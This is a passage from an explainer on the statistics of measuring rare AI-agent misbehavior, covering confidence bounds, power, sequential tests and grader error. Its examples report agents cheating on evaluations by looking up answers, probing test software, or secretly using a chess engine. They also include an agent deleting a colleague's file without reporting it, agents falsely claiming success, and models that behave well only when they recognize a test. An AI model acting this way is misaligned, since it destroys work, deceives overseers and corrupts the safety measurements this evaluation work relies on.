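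The calculation for one run per scenario is a version of McNemar's test (1947). Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use the test in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* to check whether a cheaper way of running a model has made its answers less accurate. Both versions answer the same questions, and the test counts only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

Pairing the results this way can make a test much more sensitive. If both versions are right about half the time and disagree on 10% of questions, treating their scores as independent makes the standard error of the difference 2.2 times too large. With the paired test, the researchers detected a drop of only 0.79 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, with a p-value of about 0.00002.

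A tester with several runs per scenario can keep this advantage without counting the repeats as independent. For each scenario, they subtract one agent's rate from the other's. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √N. If both agents tend to misbehave in the same scenarios, much of the variation between scenarios cancels out.

### What Gray Swan's ranking can support

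In December 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. In one of its tests, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

The five repeats were of each *variant*, and the published rates show that at least some scenarios had more than five runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% would be a single run if each of the 25 scenarios had been run five times, for 125 runs in total, but GPT-6.2 Sol's rate of 1.1% rules this out. For Sol's rate to be 1.1%, its 25 scenario rates must add up to about 0.275. With five runs or fewer per scenario, one cheating run would add 0.2, 0.25 or at least 0.33 to this sum, and two would add at least 0.4, so no combination gives a rate that rounds to 1.1%.

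Still, 125 runs are a useful benchmark. If one run in 125 cheats, the Wilson interval for the cheating rate is about 0.1% to 4.4%, which includes the 4.1% that Gray Swan measured for Claude Fable 5.2. If ρ is 0.5 and the runs are equivalent to only 42 independent ones, the upper bound rises to about 10%.

Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives its interval as 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 125 to 140 independent runs. A measured rate of 20% in each of five scenarios and zero in the other 20 would also give an interval of roughly this width.

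The table below shows how large a gap between two models must be for chance to be an unlikely explanation. It uses the normal approximation, which is rough for the lowest rates, and treats the two models' results as independent.

| Models and rates | Gap in points | Gap needed with 125 independent runs | Gap needed with 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%), Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | 3.3 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
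| Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%), Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%), Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) | 10.0 | 7.0 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.7 (50.9%), Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 11.9 | 12.2 | 21.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%), Grok 4.7 (50.9%) | 46.8 | 9.4 | 16.3 |

The data are strong evidence that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat far more than the models at the top of the table. Opus 5.5 probably cheats less than Opus 5. Astra's measured rate is a fifth of Fable 5.2's, but the averages alone don't show that Astra cheats less, or that Fable 5.2 cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon. More repeats of each scenario would hardly change the last column, because 25 scenarios with a ρ of 0.5 never give more information than 50 independent runs.

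A paired comparison could settle some of the closer cases, since all the models faced the same scenarios. If the scenario rates of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have a correlation of 0.5, the gap needed with 125 independent runs falls from 12.2 points to about 8.6, and the difference between them becomes convincing. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes results for each model in each environment, so outsiders can make such a comparison. But with only 11 environments, a tester who just counts which of two models cheats less in each would need one model to do better in at least 10 to get a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

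The intervals may also be too narrow, because scenarios in the same environment share tools and perhaps the same loophole. An agent that cheats in one may therefore be more likely to cheat in another. The 25 scenarios would then provide less information than 25 independent ones, so a careful tester would group the results by environment when calculating the intervals.

First place also calls for caution because, among 20 models with uncertain rates, the one with the lowest measured rate is likely to have had some luck. Its rate would probably be somewhat higher in a new test. Even if all the models were equally prone to cheat, comparing all 190 pairs at the usual 5% threshold would produce about nine or ten false differences.

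A different set of scenarios can change the results more than any of these calculations. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are tied in Gray Swan's test, but on an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30% (peralice, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating occurred in two environments, so its average would have been close to zero without them and much higher with more like them.

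## How many runs it takes to detect a rare failure

An agent that completes 300 runs without cheating may still have a cheating rate of 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 clean runs is 4.9% (0.99^300). Higher rates make a clean result less likely, so a tester can rule out rates above 1% with about 95% confidence, but lower rates remain possible.

### The rule of three

An agent with a per-run rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of n clean runs, if the runs are independent. After a clean test, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

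(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for groups of more than 30 patients. For smaller groups, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After ten runs without a failure, the exact bound is 26%, while the rule of three gives 30%.

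Solving the exact equation for n gives the number of clean runs a tester needs:

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

A plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs to rule out a rate of 1%, and a plan that allows two needs 628. The tester has to choose the plan before starting.

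Agents whose failure rate is below the limit often fail a test that allows no failures. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing the test for a 1% limit. Even at 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, the chance is only 74%. For an 80% chance of passing, the true rate has to be about 0.075% or lower.

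### What a clean result assumes

The 300 runs may not be independent. If they are 12 repeats of each of 25 scenarios, and the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the design effect reduces the effective sample size to 25, and the upper bound on the failure rate across similar scenarios is 11%.

The bound also applies only to the kind of scenario tested. If an agent cheats only when a task is impossible, and every task in the test had a solution, the agent could pass any number of runs. A model that can recognize tests is a harder case. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) considers a model with even odds of being misaligned. If misaligned, it would have an independent 1% chance of misbehaving in each task. About 1,000 clean tests would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned model would recognize the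 tests and behave well in all of them, the odds would stay at 50:50.

Finally, the grader may miss failures. If it catches a share s of them, it finds failures at a rate of s × p, so the bound on the true rate is 3/(s × n). If the grader catches 60%, the bound after 300 clean runs is 1.7%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when their study reports none.

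### Seeing, bounding and comparing

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. It rises with the number of runs and the size of the effect. It also depends on the *significance level*, the false positive rate the tester accepts. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level.

The easiest task is to see at least one failure, which is enough to show that the agent can misbehave. If the agent fails in 1% of runs, 69 runs have a 50% chance of including at least one failure, 161 have an 80% chance, and 299 have a 95% chance.

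Bounding the failure rate takes the same 299 runs if none of them fails. But if the agent does fail 1% of the time, getting a bound close to that rate takes far more. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, gives 13,891 observations for an expected 95% upper bound of 1.15%, and 29,799 for a bound of 1.10%.

Showing that one system fails less often than another is usually even harder. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove their safety. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. Estimating such a rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the fleet's rate was 20% below the human rate, with 80% power, would take 11 billion miles.

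By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is nearly enough for the first task, provided there were no deaths, but less than 3% of what the comparison requires.

### Has a training change halved the failure rate?

Suppose a company changes how it trains an agent, and the true cheating rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the measured difference is

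√((p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2))/n).

A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed measurement has an 80% chance of falling no more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean. The true gap must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, which gives

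n = 2.80² × (p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)) / (p_1 − p_2)².

With rates of 1% and 0.5%, this is 7.85 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 4,700 runs of each version. The company would expect about 47 failures from the old version and 23 from the new one.

When the starting rate p is low, the formula for detecting a halving simplifies to about 47/p runs per version, roughly 16 times the 3/p needed for a clean test. Showing that a rate fell from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000 runs of each version, and showing that it fell from 0.01% to 0.005% takes about 470,000.

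A company that runs each version only 1,000 times has about a 25% chance of detecting a real halving of the failure rate. It might see the expected ten failures before the change and five after, but if the change had done nothing, 15 failures would still split at least this unevenly 30% of the time.

Failing to detect an effect does not show that none exists. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had AI models write software for playing puzzle games and then revise it twice. Across 27 independent attempts, the revisions raised the average score on new games by 2.80 points, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35. The study had 80% power only for gains of about 6.5 points or more. The researchers note that the result is compatible with either no average benefit or a useful one.

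Some claims take fewer runs to test. If the change stops the cheating completely, about 790 runs of each version give 80% power, because six failures with the old version and none with the new one are enough for statistical significance. If the company already knows the old rate very precisely, it needs about 1,600 runs of the new version to show that the change halved it.

Knowing where the cheating happens also reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose all of it occurs in 5% of scenarios, and the change lowers the rate there from 20% to 10%. Detecting that drop by running both versions once in each of many random scenarios takes about 4,100 runs per version, according to the formula for paired comparisons in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Running them only in the bad scenarios takes about 200 per version, but the company would then miss any new cheating the change caused elsewhere.

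### How ordinary benchmark scores compare

Researchers often report benchmark scores from a single run of each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much such scores vary. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub with automatic tests to check each solution. It combined three open-weight models, two kinds of agent software and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

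The best and worst of the ten sweeps differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview scored from 28.8% to 32.4% with identical settings. The standard deviation between sweeps ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, and setting the temperature to zero never reduced it.

Runs of the same task diverged very early. With one kind of agent software, half of all pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs differed by the fifth token at the model's usual temperature, and by the 56th at temperature zero. In one example, two Qwen3-32B runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. After that, one run's plan was to search for a particular piece of code, and the other's was to look through the source code more generally. The first run searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program, while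 the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

The number of sweeps needed to detect a gain follows from the same reasoning as before. If σ is the standard deviation between sweeps and Δ is the gain, then

n = 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)².

With σ = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain requires 2 × (2.80 × 0.75)² = 8.8, or 9 sweeps per agent. Detecting a 1-point gain requires 35.3, or 36 sweeps. The formula treats σ as known, so a tester who must estimate it from the same data needs about ten sweeps for the 2-point gain. These figures apply only to the same 500 tasks.

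Nine sweeps of 500 runs each make 4,500 runs, about as many as it takes to show that a 1% failure rate has halved. But a 2-point gain on a score of 40% is a relative improvement of only 5%, and detecting a relative fall of that size in a failure rate, from 1% to 0.95%, would take about 600,000 runs of each version. A single sweep gives a benchmark score that is good enough for many purposes, but an agent with a 0.1% failure rate has a 61% chance of completing the sweep without a failure.

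### When a tester can stop early

Runs are expensive, so testers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But with an ordinary significance test, checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one leads to more false positives. If two agents are equally good, one check at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between them. That chance rises to 14% with five evenly spaced checks and 25% with twenty.

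Restarting the test after each failure causes the same problem. An agent that fails in 1% of runs will eventually complete 299 clean runs in a row, after about 1,900 runs on average. A tester who reported only the final 299 could make almost any agent look safe. Stopping at the first failure is fine, because the agent has already failed the test.

*Group sequential* tests set the number of checks in advance and make each one stricter than a single test would be. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald et al., 2026) uses a form that applies the same threshold at every check. With five checks, the tester stops only if the p-value is below about 0.016, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. Showing a fall from 1% to 0.5% could then take up to 5,700 runs of each version, but would average roughly 3,700. When the two rates are nearly equal, the test will seldom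 stop early.

Arviv and colleagues tried their method on results from 206 models that process images and text. Stopping once a score was accurate to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the cost of the full benchmark. The method assumes that results are independent and that the test statistic is roughly normally distributed. The second assumption is doubtful for rare misbehavior, because an early check may include only three or four failures.

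*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) defines *anytime-valid* tests as tests whose chance of a false positive stays within the chosen limit no matter when the tester stops. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets.

Suppose a tester wants to show that an agent's failure rate is below 1% and suspects it is really 0.2%. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar. Each clean run multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99 = 1.008, and each failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01 = 0.2. If the true rate is 1%, the money stays the same on average, and if the rate is higher, it shrinks. In either case, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, so the tester can rule out rates of 1% or more as soon as the money reaches $20.

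This takes 373 runs if none fail and 574 if one does, compared with 299 and 473 for fixed-length tests. The extra runs let the tester continue after a failure without having planned to, or stop at any time without a conclusion. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) uses the same threshold and notes that it is valid even when testing stops because "the budget ran out".

Bayesian testers can also stop whenever they like. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains that their conclusions depend only on the data and the prior, although the method can go wrong if the model's behavior drifts during the test. However, this guarantee is different because it doesn't limit how often a tester will wrongly pass agents whose true failure rate is exactly 1%.

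### Testing many behaviors at once

A safety test often looks for many kinds of misbehavior in the same runs. If a training change affects none of 20 behaviors and a company tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95^20), assuming the tests are independent. If the company reports only the one significant improvement, its report will be very misleading.

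The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For example, *Random-Sign IBLTs* (2026), a paper on data structures, tests each of 24 upper bounds on failure rates at 0.05/24. For 20 behaviors, the level is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and showing that the rate of one behavior fell from 1% to 0.5% takes about 8,900 runs of each version.

Clean results also need a correction when a test covers many behaviors. If each of 20 behaviors occurs in 1% of runs, a test of 299 runs will miss one of them on average. To have 95% confidence in all 20 upper bounds together, the tester replaces 3/n with 6/n, since ln(20/0.05) is about 6. Ruling out rates of 1% then takes 597 clean runs. The number of runs needed grows slowly as behaviors are added, and the bound for 200 behaviors is 8.3/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with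 application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops bounds for a related quantity, the probability of the most common outcome that does not appear in a sample.

A company can avoid the correction by choosing one main behavior in advance or by counting runs that contain any of the 20 behaviors. The combined rate is higher than the rate of any single behavior, so studying it takes fewer runs, but a large fall in a common minor behavior could hide a rise in a rare serious one.

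### Why small studies exaggerate

When a study with low power finds a difference, it usually overestimates it. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives an example in which 65% of people prefer one chatbot to another. A survey of 100 people has over 80% power to detect this preference, while a survey of 25 has only about 30%. With 25 people, the result is significant only if at least 18, or 72%, prefer the better chatbot, so every significant result in its favor overstates the true 65%.

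The same thing happens with the company that runs each version of its agent 1,000 times. The true rates are 1% and 0.5%, so the expected counts are ten failures before the change and five after, which isn't a significant difference. When the company does get a significant result, it will typically have found about 13 failures before the change and three after. It would then announce that training had removed three quarters of the cheating, when it had removed half. With 4,700 runs of each version, significant results would overstate the difference by only about 12% on average.

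A small study can even get the direction of an effect wrong, although this is rare unless the power is very low. Card and colleagues also warn that publishing only significant results distorts the published record. They estimated that only 46% of the improvements they collected from papers on language benchmarks came from adequately powered comparisons.

More runs of both versions will correct the exaggeration, but only if the company analyzes them separately from the original 2,000. Combining the new runs with the old ones would keep part of the lucky result in the estimate.

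## How definitions and graders change the rate

More runs make a rate more precise, but the rate still depends on what counts as misbehavior and how well the grader detects it. For these reasons, two careful audits of similar agents on similar tasks can produce rates that differ by a factor of 100.

### Three audits of the same hacking tasks

Cybench is a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, in which an agent has to find a secret string called a flag. Solutions to many of the challenges are online, so an agent with internet access can look up the answer. Three audits measured cheating rates on Cybench of 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1%.

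The lowest figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. It is the share of logs in which cheating led to a successful solution (Hamin and Edelman). CAISI found four such cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, which implies about 1,300 logs at the reported rate. Stein, Brown and colleagues found 16 cases among 464 successful runs in April 2026. The highest figure comes from *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the security company Dreadnode. The researchers ran 22 models on 23 of the challenges under three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 78 of the 210 successful runs involved it.

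| | CAISI | Stein, Brown and colleagues | Kouremetis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.3% of all runs | 3.4% of successful runs | 37.1% of successful runs |
| What counts | Solving the task with an answer found online | Solving it with a published solution or by overwriting tests | Succeeding in a run that includes any attempt to look up the solution or probe the test software |
| Models that cheated | 2 of the 11 named | 4 | 21 of 22 |

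The choice of denominator changes Dreadnode's rate. Its agents succeeded in 210 of 506 runs, so the 78 cases are 37.1% of successes but 15.4% of all runs. This explains a factor of 2.4 in the gap with CAISI, but none of the elevenfold gap with Stein, Brown and colleagues, who also counted only successes.

Dreadnode's definition also covers probing the test software, for instance by reading a flag file in the agent's own sandbox. This barely affects the rate, because 161 of the 167 runs with an attempt involved a web search. Without the other six runs, the rate would still be at least 34.3% of successes.

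The choice of models matters more. If CAISI's logs were spread evenly over the 11 models it names, o3 and GPT-5 cheated in about 1.7% of their runs, which is still a ninth of Dreadnode's 15.4%. Nobody has measured how much of the remaining gap comes from newer models, from Dreadnode's dedicated search tools (CAISI's agents had to use the command line) or from the counting rule. Dreadnode counts a success as cheating even if the search found nothing and the agent then solved the challenge honestly.

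Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may get lower rates because their instructions already discourage cheating. That can't explain CAISI's figure, because CAISI's instructions didn't tell models not to look up flags, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

Whether failed attempts are counted also makes a large difference to the rate. All 14 models in one CAISI analysis tried at least once to guess a flag from clues in the task, and some did so in most of their attempts. No guess worked, so the 0.3% figure doesn't include any of them.

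Dreadnode's audit and AISI's audit of its own hacking tasks both count attempts, and three models appear in both. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's figures:

| Runs with an attempt to cheat | AISI | Dreadnode, no instruction | Dreadnode, cheating forbidden | Dreadnode, cheating means automatic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
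| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

Each Dreadnode figure comes from only 23 runs, but changing the instructions clearly changes the rate a lot. AISI's figures all fall within the range these changes produce.

The definition also affects how much cheating seems to inflate scores. With no instruction about cheating, GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges but solved only two honestly, which Kouremetis and colleagues describe as fivefold inflation. When the instructions forbade cheating, it solved nine honestly. Across all models, honest solutions rose from 132 with no instruction to 174 with the strictest one, so the models could probably have solved many of the 78 cheated challenges without cheating.

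### Was using a chess engine against the rules?

Dreadnode's agents had a search tool, and in the first condition nothing forbade them from looking up solutions. Hamin and Edelman would still count looking them up as cheating, because they define cheating by whether the solution undermines what the task is meant to measure. Someone who thinks cheating requires breaking a known rule might disagree.

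A chess experiment from November 2026 shows how much the measured rate can depend on the definition of reward hacking. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test by Dean Valentine in which GPT-6 Astra plays against a strong chess program. The instructions said that the test measured "your ability" and listed Python and a chess library as available, but didn't mention Stockfish, a chess engine that Astra could also reach. Astra used Stockfish in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final answer.

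Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a file that defined them as the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not mention engines or tools. Astra read it, used the engine in 0 of 5 games and lost them all. That result is compatible with a rate of engine use as high as 45%, but chance can't plausibly explain the fall from 20 out of 20.

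Hoang also tried 41 other prompt configurations and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" cut engine use to 1 game in 10. A linked definition that read only "Your own knowledge" left it at 3 in 10.

Hoang argues that the results weaken the claim that Astra knowingly broke a rule. In a comment, Brendan Long objected that you can't safely rely on an AI that needs such precise wording, because you have to know before asking that it will do what you meant. These arguments concern different behaviors. The original rate is 20 out of 20 if the behavior is using an engine when the purpose of the test rules it out. The original games can't provide a rate for breaking an explicit rule, because they had no explicit rule about engines. The change in behavior also doesn't prove that Astra had misunderstood the first version, since the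 definition may have worked by signaling that the tester cared about this point.

Clear rules help graders as well as agents. When CAISI rewrote its instructions to state exactly what was allowed, its model graders produced fewer false positives.

### When most flags are false

A grader can miss misbehavior or flag a clean run. Its *sensitivity* is the share of runs with misbehavior that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity.

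Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 run in 10,000, and the grader catches every case but also flags 1 clean run in 1,000. In a million runs, it will flag 100 real cases and about 1,000 clean runs. Only 9% of its flags are real, and the observed rate of 0.11% is 11 times the true rate. The same grader works well when misbehavior is common:

| True rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are real |
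|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 9% |

### Correcting the observed rate

If a tester knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can work backward from the observed rate. Flags come from real cases and from clean runs, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

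Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders, estimating sensitivity and specificity from human-labeled examples. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the correction with more recent methods.

Correcting for classifier errors sometimes barely changes the result. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in add-ons for AI agents and found them in 26.1%. Its classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, so the corrected rate is 0.203/0.767, or 26.5%. The false positives and missed vulnerabilities almost cancel out, but only because the true rate is close to 25%. If 1% of the add-ons were vulnerable, the same classifier would flag 6.6%.

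The correction would also be useless at that point. The 94.2% specificity comes from 137 harmless add-ons, eight of which the classifier wrongly flagged, so the Wilson interval for the false-positive rate is about 3% to 11%. With an observed rate of 6.6%, the corrected rate is 4.5% if the false-positive rate is 3%, and −6% if it is 11%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the corrected rate is always negative when the observed rate is below the assumed false-positive rate.

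For rarer behaviors, the tester must know the false-positive rate very precisely. In the example with 1 case in 10,000, the observed rate is 0.11% and the true false-positive rate is 0.10%. If the tester believes the false-positive rate is 0.09%, the corrected rate will be twice the true one. If they believe it is 0.11%, the corrected rate will be about zero. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 384,000 clean runs with human labels.

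Confidence intervals have to include this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times. Each time it redrew both the sample of papers and the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Even intervals meant to include such uncertainty can fail at low rates. In a simulation in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), with a true rate of 1% and a test with 99% sensitivity and specificity, only 59% of the 95% intervals contained the true rate. (The study used a version of the correction that also adjusts for who was sampled.)

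The correction also fails when the grader catches almost nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food orders. The automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, the formula gives 0/0. In a set of 220 conversations, the model behind the check described a suspected bug in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed never used those notes.

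Given these problems, it may be better to use people alone. Lee and colleagues compare using a fixed number of human labels to measure the grader's errors with using them to estimate the rate directly from a random sample. Their formula implies that, for a 1% rate, the grader gives a more precise estimate only if its sensitivity and specificity both exceed about 99%, assuming the two are equal and the grader can process unlimited runs.

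### What votes and human audits can repair

Model graders can also change their verdicts when they grade the same item again, even at temperature zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), setting the temperature to zero reduced how often GPT-4o-mini's verdicts changed between repeats from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models choose the better of two answers, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%, depending on the benchmark.

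Many of these changes cancel out in an average. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts, but no model in Ayyagari's test switched between beating the reference model and losing to it. Random errors don't cancel out when misbehavior is rare, because the grader has far more clean runs to flag by mistake than real cases to miss.

Having a grader read each run several times and taking the majority verdict can reduce false positives. If the grader has an independent 5% chance of flagging a clean run on each reading, the chance that it does so in at least two of three readings is 0.7%. Voting doesn't help if the grader misreads the same 5% of runs every time. It can also lower sensitivity, because a subtle case that the grader notices in 40% of readings gets a majority only 35% of the time. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority verdict from three readings agreed with human judgments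 more often than a single reading did on average, and turning sampling off made the graders less accurate.

Using different models helps less than you might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The design effect for repeated runs of a scenario also applies here, so the nine votes are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

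Human reviewers can remove false positives without reading every run. In the example with a million runs, they need to read only the 1,100 or so flagged ones to find the 100 real cases. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that averages the confidence of three model graders. People then checked each success that the system attributed to cheating. CAISI chose to start with graders that flagged too much, because reviewers can discard a false flag but will never see a case that no grader flags.

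Missed cases are much harder to find. If the grader had missed another 100 cases in those million runs, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged runs would have only about a 10% chance of containing one. AISI instead tested its grader on examples of cheating that people had already found, although these may be easier to spot than undiscovered ones.

A second detector that works differently can also catch misbehavior that a model grader misses. Kouremetis and colleagues noticed that their model grader overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a program that searches for suspicious commands and search terms. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for agents that falsely claimed success and found that simple classifiers based on word frequencies caught four to eight times as many cases as the best model grader for the same amount of human review.

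### Why comparisons are more robust

Suppose a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity in two conditions. The false-positive rate then cancels out of the difference:

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the add-on classifier, the factor is 0.767. If two conditions had true rates of 10% and 5%, the measured rates would be 13.5% and 9.6%. Both are too high, but the difference between them is in the right direction and only somewhat too small. The ratio is less reliable, since a halving would look like a 28% fall.

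The measured difference between two conditions can point the wrong way if the grader's error rates differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a model grade two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen). Applying the same correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind.

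Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's errors separately for each model and reporting the difference. The most reliable method in the study, PPI++, starts with the rate that people find in a labeled sample of one model's answers, then adjusts it according to how the grader's verdicts on that sample differ from its verdicts on all the answers. The adjustment is smaller when the grader is worse. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, although by about 14 or 15 points.

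Grader errors could also affect Dreadnode's comparison of instructions, because the type of cheating changed. Under the strictest instructions, runs with a web search for the solution fell from 161 to 25, while runs that probed the test software rose from 15 to 20. If the graders were worse at spotting probing, the measured fall in cheating would be larger than the real one. But the share of runs with a cheating attempt fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. If false positives were rare, grader error could explain the whole fall only if the graders' sensitivity dropped to about a quarter of its original value. That is unlikely, so the instructions almost certainly reduced cheating, even though neither percentage is exact.

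## Estimating failures too rare to observe

By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. At $5 a run, testing a single scenario would cost $15 million. Yet an agent with that failure rate would fail about a thousand times in a billion runs. Testing on realistic requests has the same limit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that even OpenAI's simulated deployment loses precision once a behavior is rare enough.

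Testers can estimate the rate of a failure they have never observed in two main ways. They can test a modest number of inputs, measure how close the model comes to failing on each, and extrapolate to the worst result expected from a much larger number. Or they can deliberately make failures common, count them, and correct the estimate for the increase. Both methods work best on short answers from models whose internals the tester can see, so they are hard to apply to agents.

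### How close an input comes to causing a failure

The *elicitation probability* of an input is the probability that the model's sampled output for that input shows the target behavior. An input with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will look harmless in almost any test. It is still 100,000 times more likely to produce the behavior than an input with a probability of 1 in a billion, and a tester who knows the two probabilities can use that difference.

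Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, built a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They forecast three quantities for a deployment of n inputs:

- the *worst-query risk*, which is the largest elicitation probability among the n inputs
- the *behavior frequency*, which is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%
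- the *aggregate risk*, which is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each input once

The aggregate risk can be high even if no single input is dangerous, because small chances add up over many inputs.

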